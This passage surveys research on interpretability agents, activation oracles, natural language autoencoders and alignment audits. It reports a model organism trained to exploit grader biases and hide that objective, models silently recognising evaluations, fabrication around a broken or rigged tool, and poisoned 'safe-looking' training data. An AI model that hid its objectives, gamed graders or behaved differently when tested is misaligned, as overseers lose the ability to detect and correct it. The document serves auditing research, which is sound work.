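Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 finished less than a point behind Kimi K3, a gap within the variation between runs. Each agent's three runs all ended with the same feature on only 20% to 55% of tasks, depending on the agent.

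### How far the reference can be trusted

Tan and colleagues call the reference "Expert", but it doesn't measure how well a person does the same task. They took the cat feature from a steering preset on Neuronpedia. For the other concepts, they checked candidate features on the same texts they later used to score the agents, which gives the reference an advantage.

The large gap in steering scores shows that a feature can detect a concept well and still produce it poorly when used for steering. The agents might still be good at steering experiments, because here they had no tool for steering and had to choose a feature from its activations alone.

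A search for a Portuguese feature shows how the reference can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the reference feature without knowing it was the reference, and it scored 20.96 on a Portuguese passage but 33.67 on an English passage about the Portuguese language. Sol instead submitted a weaker feature that scored 7.04 on the Portuguese passage and 0 on the English one. In the evaluation, Sol's feature separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.75 against 85.00). But its average rank was 643, compared with 13 for the reference, so it received 3.97 for rank and 64.24 overall. Kimi K3 submitted the reference feature and received 95, although someone who wanted to detect Portuguese text might reasonably prefer Sol's choice.

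Other low scores came from the agents' own mistakes. Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate feature on a Portuguese text and its English translation, saw that it scored 3.81 on the Portuguese and 4.50 on the English, and submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for reports of clinical symptoms. The feature it chose scored 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible. When the evaluator steered Gemma with that feature and asked it to introduce itself, Gemma responded as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

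Testing more features didn't guarantee a better choice. Claude Opus 5 directly tested about 80 features per task and Kimi K3 about 32, but their overall results were nearly the same. Both could write useful comparisons, so how good a search was often depended on how the agent interpreted the numbers.

A feature can also get a high steering score while producing broken text. For property listings, two features chosen by agents scored 90 and 94 on steering, while the reference scored 39. However, 32.5% and 52.5% of the answers they produced were incoherent or badly repetitive, which the steering score does not account for.

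### Explaining circuits that people have already studied

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tests agents on six circuits that earlier researchers had located and explained. The agent receives a list of a circuit's components and has to describe what each one does. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components and come from models as large as LLaMA-7B.

The best known of them lets GPT-2 Small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The full circuit has 26 attention heads, and the agent received 18 of them, which fall into six groups. One group, called name movers, copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and another keeps the name movers from copying "John".

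The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, can apply the logit lens to a component's output, look at where a head attends, and patch activations between prompts it writes itself. Like the agents that study single features, it repeatedly forms hypotheses and tests them with experiments. A separate call to Claude then groups components with similar descriptions.

In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. On a prompt in which Gregory gives something to Joseph, 81% of the head's attention went to "Joseph", and the logit lens showed that the head strongly promoted that name. The agent then tried other verbs, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. Patching the head lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent concluded that the head promotes the name of a person who hasn't yet acted, but doesn't do this for companies. This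 conclusion fits the published description and adds a possible limit to it.

The agent analysed every component three times, making 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per analysis. GPT-5 judged how well the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. Despite its extra autonomy, the agent did about as well as the one-pass baseline, which was given the tools' results for ten preselected prompts. Neither consistently matched the human explanations.

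### Memory, guesswork and doubtful answers

Claude may have memorized some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the Mary and John circuit without giving it tools, it named the right group for at least 16 of the 18 heads, though it also put two heads in a group where they didn't belong. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during the experiments and used different terms from the original paper in most of its descriptions. Its answers also contained mistakes, which might have suggested that it was working everything out for itself.

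To see whether Claude was using the evidence at all, the researchers mixed each tool's results with a randomly shuffled copy:

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled} .$$

Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially. Claude can't have relied on memory alone, because then the noise wouldn't have lowered its accuracy. But memory might still have helped Claude interpret partly corrupted results, and the test can't distinguish that from skill at finding a pattern in noisy data.

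An agent can also guess an explanation it has never read. For example, another circuit tracks objects in boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F... Box F contains the". Claude said it didn't know the published findings about this circuit, but it often described a procedure broadly like the one in the paper. Such a task has only a few sensible solutions, and an agent can infer them from an example prompt.

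Some of the human explanations may be wrong or incomplete as well. Earlier researchers had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head could still have that role in the original task, but an agent that described it differently wouldn't necessarily be mistaken. In the box circuit, several heads that supposedly fetched the right object also didn't do so consistently across 500 examples.

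Comparing final answers also gives no credit for the investigation. An agent that tests whether its explanation holds for new verbs and names scores the same as one that guesses the published answer.

### Testing a grouping by swapping heads

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a test that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers make two exchanges for each pair. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what the heads write (OV). The distance between heads is

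$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the next-word probabilities change.

A silhouette score then measures how well the groups fit these distances. For one head, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is

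$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, s is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for five of the six circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
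| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated systems scored higher than random grouping but usually lower than the published groups. In four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more closely with the published ones.

The test scores only the grouping, so a system could group the right heads and describe them completely wrongly without losing points. Heads in different layers may also do the same job but read information in different forms, in which case swapping them would make them look less alike than they are.

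### Circuits with a known program

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided relying on published findings by using 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had trained to carry out known programs. The training kept each step of a program in a particular component, so the correct role of all 163 components was known. Khan and colleagues left out the Mary and John task because an agent might remember it.

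The agent HYVE observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test fails, it can propose another role, up to three in all. HYVE studied a small transformer that outputs, at each position in a sequence of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it should return 0, 1/2, 1/3. HYVE found that the output of the first MLP block differed by about 2.65 between "x" and other letters, but by less than 0.1 among the other letters. It then swapped the block's outputs for "x" and "c". The model's answer shifted almost completely to what it would have been for the other letter, which confirmed that the block detects "x".

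The table gives HYVE's results with four language models. The description score runs from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct descriptions.

| Model | Correct role category | Description score | Correct overall task | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
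| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. On a smaller set, these scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

The role categories are a weak test because there are only five, and a component's type rules out several of them. An agent that ran no experiments and called every MLP block a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator" would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%). The description scores are more informative, and the best is only 0.59.

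The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, but they had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half its code failed, while Claude wrote more reliable code but designed weaker tests.

Testing agents on unfamiliar circuits prevents them from relying on memorized papers, but they can still guess. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same Claude model as HYVE. It identified the overall task as often as HYVE did, about 77% of the time. But it carried out an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the transformer. A correct summary of the task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

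Results on these small transformers may not predict results on ordinary models. Khan and colleagues tried HYVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the small transformers, had only one correct. It often treated a component as the cause of the answer because the logit lens showed the answer in the component's output, although interventions showed little effect. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the patching test is meant to catch mistakes like Gemini's.

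### Whole studies with Mechanist

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a hypothesis, runs the experiments, checks the results and revises its work. A person supplies the topic and the criteria for success. The system can draw on a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies and a library of 32 methods, each with code and notes on how it can fail.

Wang and colleagues measured Mechanist's reliability by giving it the main claims of 16 interpretability papers and having it design experiments to test them without access to the papers. Three human experts gave it scores between 83% and 92% for its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 percentage points lower. Language model judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by smaller margins.

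Blocking access to a paper doesn't remove what the model learnt about it in training. Unless the 16 papers appeared after that training ended, the model may already have learnt their results, which is the same problem as with the published circuits. Mechanist was also told which claim to test, so the scores measure how carefully it can check a finding rather than how often it can make one.

In one of its own investigations, Mechanist studied how models handle false beliefs. If a model is told that James wrongly believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, it should give the real location when asked where the final is, and Los Angeles when asked where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head reduced accuracy on the belief question from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the reality question stayed at 0.71. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the reality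 question from 0.78 to 0.21. Switching off random heads had little effect.

These are good controls, but the division into a few heads didn't hold for every model. In Pythia-2.8B, accuracy about reality depended on a group of 25 heads. In Pythia-410M, Mechanist found no clear location for either ability. Yet when it amplified the relevant heads to improve the models' answers, Pythia-410M had the biggest gain (15.3 percentage points), so the gain is weak evidence for the theory, even if the method is useful.

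Mechanist also investigated training data that looks harmless. It fine-tuned a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a second model on them. The second model chose unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for one trained on answers from an ordinary model. GPT-4o gave only a single yes-or-no verdict on each answer, so some subtly bad advice may have remained in the training data. The first model is also given as Qwen3.5-9B in one part of the paper and Qwen2.5-7B in another. This discrepancy matters because both models start from the same weights in the standard version of the experiment.

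Mechanist also worked with Evo 2, a model that generates DNA. It searched the labels of an existing sparse autoencoder and found a feature associated with helices, a common shape in proteins. Steering with this feature raised the predicted helical content of the resulting proteins from 43.8% to 56.6%, while a random feature had no such effect. Stronger steering produced more helices but fewer valid genes, so Mechanist chose the highest strength that largely preserved valid genes. Another model predicted the protein structures, which were not measured in a laboratory.

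### Gradients, dictionaries and training

The circuit agents in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and HYVE need neither gradients nor a trained dictionary, but SAEScientist-Bench requires a dictionary because the agent chooses among the dictionary's features. Mechanist's library covers a much wider range.

| Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Running the model | Logit lens, attention patterns, activation patching, switching off heads |
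| Computing gradients | Ranking heads for the belief study, attribution patching, gradient-based circuit discovery |
| A dictionary trained beforehand | Searching Gemma Scope, steering Evo 2 with a feature |
| Training a small network | Probes, tuned lens |
| Fine-tuning a language model | The study of unsafe laboratory advice |

Mechanist ranked heads for the belief study using only gradients, which it squared and summed for each head. To improve the language model's answers, it also trained a small probe to classify whether a question was about reality or somebody's belief, and used the result to choose which heads to amplify. Wang and colleagues describe this intervention as needing no additional training, which is true of the language model but not of the probe.

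Swapping heads is hard to classify under a rule against AI training AI because it temporarily changes the target's weights without any training. The concept-erasing method PISCES is similarly hard to classify.

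## Training language models to describe activations

The agents described so far work from measurements, such as which texts activate a feature or the effect of patching a head. Another approach is to give the activation itself to a language model and have the model describe it.

### What a model can read without training

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use a frozen model to describe activations. A researcher records an activation while the model reads one text, then inserts it into a second prompt, for example in place of the "x" in "Describe the following: x". The model continues as if it had read a word with the activation's meaning.

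A language model that hasn't been trained to describe activations does so unreliably, because its first layer normally receives word embeddings, which are quite different from middle-layer activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave middle-layer activations to copies of a model without this training, and the copies produced nonsense. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models without this training simple yes-or-no questions about activations, and the answers were close to chance. They suspect that the wording of the prompt was partly to blame, and such sensitivity to wording is a weakness in a measuring tool.

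### Activation oracles

LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the reader model. Its training data are conversations in which a hidden instruction gives the chatbot some trait, such as talking like a pirate. The reader receives activations from the conversation and a question, such as what tone the assistant uses. The correct answer is known because it follows from the instruction.

An activation oracle is a LatentQA reader with more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues start from a copy of the target and add a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that work alongside the copy's own weights. Training changes only the adapter. The million or so training examples are of three kinds:

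- questions from LatentQA about hidden instructions
- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive
- predictions of the 1 to 20 tokens just before or after a stretch of text, given only activations from that stretch

The third kind needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it.

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

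$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} .$$

If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then h has length 5 and h′ = (3, 9). Only the direction of the target's activation v affects h′, so a strong activation and a weak one that point the same way give the oracle the same input.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that withhold information. In the Taboo game, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about one word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on the original model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It also identified secret instructions in 59% of cases, against 52%. Black-box methods did as well or better on some of these tasks. The best of them simply started the user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

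In another test, the researchers trained facts about 100 invented people into several models and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for untrained readers, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. These scores are low, but the facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracle must have extracted something the target model had learned.

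Predictive concept decoders, a variant from 2025, pass the activation through a bottleneck before it reaches the reader. Only a few learned concepts can be active in the bottleneck at once, much as in a sparse autoencoder. The reader must base its answer on those concepts, which ties the answer more closely to the activation.

### Vague answers, blind spots and false confidence

Oracles proved harder to use outside these tests. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that the released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to check, and confidently made up details when pushed to be specific. Some apparent successes came from what they call text inversion. An activation carries much of the nearby text, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any model that had read it could.

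Training an oracle on a suspect model's own activations can make it worse at revealing what that model hides. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, then trained oracles on several of them. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

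A probe could still read the word from the oracle's own activations, and removing the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 made the oracle more likely to say it. The oracle may have failed to report the word because the word was present in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one answer from another. The study covers five words and one base model, and the gap was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word. Even so, the result is a reason to train oracles on an earlier version of the suspect model, if the auditor has one without the flaw.

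The confidence that oracles report is also a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, May 2026) tested four oracles in 6,000 trials each, prompting them to name a hidden word and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B answered "100" almost every time. In a second version, called forced choice, the researchers calculated the probability the oracle assigned to each of the 20 possible words and took the most probable as its answer. The AUROC columns in the table show how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 for guessing.

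| Target | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The oracles therefore had more information than their written answers showed. In most of the wrong answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and wrote something generic like "secret" or "password". But forced choice needs a list of possible answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have one.

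Without a list, the auditor can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, sampled ten answers per question in the Taboo game. Accuracy was 46.6% across all cases and 94.3% where at least eight answers agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They thought many LatentQA questions couldn't be answered from the activations, which would teach an oracle to guess. They replaced them with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to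 0.310. Reading five neighbouring layers, training on text the target had written, and doubling the strength of the inserted activation brought it to 0.435.

The new questions at first led to more invented details because the oracle's answers became more specific. Later changes raised the score for avoiding such details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still describe hallucination as frequent, and note that an auditor can often learn as much by reading the target's written reasoning.

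### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Oracles can only train on questions whose answers somebody already knows. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoids this by checking its descriptions against the activation itself. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the target:

- The verbalizer is a full copy. It receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages.
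- The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description and predicts the activation, using its own activation at the last token and a learned linear map with an offset.

The reconstructor sees nothing but the text, so the text has to carry whatever the reconstructor needs.

Training starts with imitation of summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut documents off at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. Claude read each shortened document and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude had only the text, so its summaries don't describe the actual activations, but they give the verbalizer and reconstructor the same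 kind of description to start from.

In the main phase, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions. If h is an activation and AR(z) is the reconstructor's prediction from description z, both models train to reduce the average error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns by regression, with gradient descent moving its prediction for each description closer to the real activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of discrete word choices and the error has no gradient with respect to them. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower error more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more probable and the third less. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it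 learned in the first phase.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always predicting the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. After the summaries, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Descriptions of activations from Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also became more informative about the text and the model's behaviour, though some of the gains were small. On a set of classification questions, for example, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

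### What NLAs found in Claude

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, well before the answer began and before any obvious clue in the message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

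In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and gradient-based circuit tracing supported this. In both cases the NLA supplied a hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from other sources.

Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes. In one experiment, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the two outputs. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house"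 about half the time.

That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers much more common. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

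The most important use so far has been to detect whether Claude recognizes a test without saying so. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grader judged that any of them referred to an evaluation. Two of the authors had checked the grader by hand. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as did steering Claude away from thoughts of being tested.

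Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. An activation that tracked only artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to the same changes. The objection is fair, and the published experiments don't settle it. Prompts that look artificial but plainly aren't tests might help distinguish the two explanations.

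### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

The loss compares only the two activations, so it doesn't require the description between them to be correct, or even in English. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The summaries and the penalty for drifting from them keep the text readable, but they don't ensure that it is true.

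A description could also be a private code, whose words mean something to the reconstructor that they don't mean to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in all five standard training runs in small artificial settings where the correct content of every activation was known. The verbalizer would state a false detail, and changing that detail made the reconstruction worse, which showed that the reconstructor relied on it. A second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output mostly didn't. Swapping reconstructors is a useful test for larger NLAs too, because a paraphrase can preserve a false statement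 along with whatever it signals.

False details can also survive training because they don't affect the reconstruction. In one of Anthropic's examples, a text about Korean historical records led to a description that named a particular source the text didn't mention. The name still points to Korean history, so the reconstruction can still be good. Dingeto tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a separate check, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

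### How much of the text is wrong

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to compare descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic with the texts that produced the activations. The judge classified between 76% and 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted. "Unsupported" includes claims that the text neither confirms nor rules out, so not all of the claims are false, but many clearly are. For a sentence that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description included the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

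The same descriptions were still informative. Given only a description, the judge picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. In the passage about the singer, for example, all three names were wrong, but they correctly indicated that the text was about somebody's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and trust a specific claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They found that claims about themes and recurring claims were more often correct, but they could check this only for claims about the text. Nobody knows whether it also holds for claims about what the model is thinking.

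More training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked what a reader could learn from the descriptions over 500 rounds of training. Scores on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less useful for working out how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving.

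Bazzani and Mossing also have some of the best evidence that the descriptions contain real information. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

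Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding true ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but mainly by becoming vague. For example, one description had wrongly placed a Korean language event at particular universities, and the new version mentioned only a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for the last 50 rounds improved accuracy while causing much less vagueness. They also let the verbalizer read 28 layers instead of one, which helped it detect concepts that are clearest in early layers.

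Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task so that the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Their version, Flow-NLA, can reward correct descriptions that the original task doesn't. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbalizer correctly describes it as "horizontal". This rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, as do all four directions. In the original task, the reconstructor's best single guess is therefore no better than it would be without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward. If the reconstructor also has a noisy copy that lies between up and right, it can use the description to choose right, and the verbalizer is rewarded.

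The table compares the share of unsupported or contradicted claims under the two methods.

| Target | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as informative as before. Even with Flow-NLA, though, most claims have no support in the text.

Dingeto's solution, RECAP, adds simple classifiers during the target's training and rewards the target for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial settings, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, the verbalizers got 44% to 46% right, compared with almost none before. But somebody has to choose the facts in advance, so RECAP can't help an auditor find an objective that nobody thought of.

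### What training changes and what it costs

The target's weights stay fixed throughout, except in RECAP. Training an oracle changes an adapter on a copy of the target, and training an NLA changes two copies of the target. After training, the reader's weights are frozen, and reading an activation takes only forward passes.

An oracle takes less compute to train than an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-8B in 10 hours on one H100 chip, and one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in 90 hours on a slightly newer chip. The reinforcement learning stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

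To reduce the number of descriptions needed, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. This works better when the information is spread throughout the text. When Qwen3-8B made up a result because a tool was broken, signs of the fabrication appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging over it made them easier to find. In Taboo, information about the secret word was mainly in the activations at the start of the model's answer, so averaging diluted it.

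A trained reader often also works on fine-tuned versions of its target model. Karvonen and colleagues relied on this for their Taboo oracles, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer too, though they didn't study this closely. An agent that isn't allowed to train language models could therefore still use a published oracle or NLA on a model derived from the same base model. For a new model family, someone else would have to train a reader first.

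## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

An alignment audit systematically investigates whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing an objective its developers didn't want. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) defines a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it in many kinds of situation, including ones not in its training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked. Because this definition depends only on behaviour, an auditor can show that a model has an objective without finding it in the activations.

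Auditors usually start with open questions and write down whatever seems odd. In an example from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account of the research, a model puts chocolate in a sushi recipe and explains vaguely that it adds depth of flavour. The auditors then form hypotheses. The model may have learned from strange recipes, or the chocolate may serve some wider aim. These hypotheses predict different behaviour on requests unrelated to food, so the auditors test the model on code, poems and medical questions. If it behaves oddly there too, they look for a root cause that would explain all the oddities. They can search the training data, examine the model's features or try to trick the model into revealing the cause. Their report names the cause and lists the behaviours that follow from it.

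In a real audit, nobody has the correct answer to check the report against. For practice, one group of researchers therefore trains a model organism with a chosen objective, and another group, which isn't told the objective, tries to identify it.

### A chatbot that exploits its grader's mistakes

Marks and colleagues made their model organism from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chatbots like this are trained partly with a reward model, a separate network meant to score answers as a human would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about those mistakes could optimize for high scores instead of good answers.

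The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. The fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to Python code that breaks the language's naming conventions, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers trained the model on documents written by a language model, including a food blog and a research abstract, that presented these biases as findings of an Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, using example answers and reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those biases.

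The other five biases served as a check on what the model had learned. For each bias, the researchers calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{answers that apply the bias}}{\text{answers in which it could apply}} .$$

The exploitation rate also rose for the other five biases, which a model that had only learned 47 habits would have no reason to show. The researchers also placed an article about a new bias, a preference for code blocks, among unrelated news stories. When asked about a story on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block. It followed the preferences of reward models more often than those of, for example, mathematicians, so it had not just become easier to influence.

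At first the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. The researchers therefore made one of the 52 biases a tendency of reward models to give very low scores to such admissions. They also included attempts to extract the model's secret in its reinforcement learning.

### Four teams investigate the model

Four teams who knew nothing of this training then audited the model. They had about a day for open investigation and up to two more days to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. This was one of the five biases that the model had only read about. A report counted as correct if it attributed the habit to the reward-model biases that the model knew about and listed more than 90% of them.

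Three teams received the model's weights and its training data, including 4.5 million pretraining texts. About 450 of those texts (0.01%) were the invented documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only exchange messages with the model. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about reward-model biases, which was the decisive step.

| Team | Access | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
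|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Failed after more than 14 | Failed after more than 70 |

One researcher did the decisive work for Team 1 by checking which SAE features fired while the model read sentences about undesirable AI behaviour. The second sentence, which described the assistant as an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours, activated a feature for reward-model bias. That feature led the researcher directly to the invented documents.

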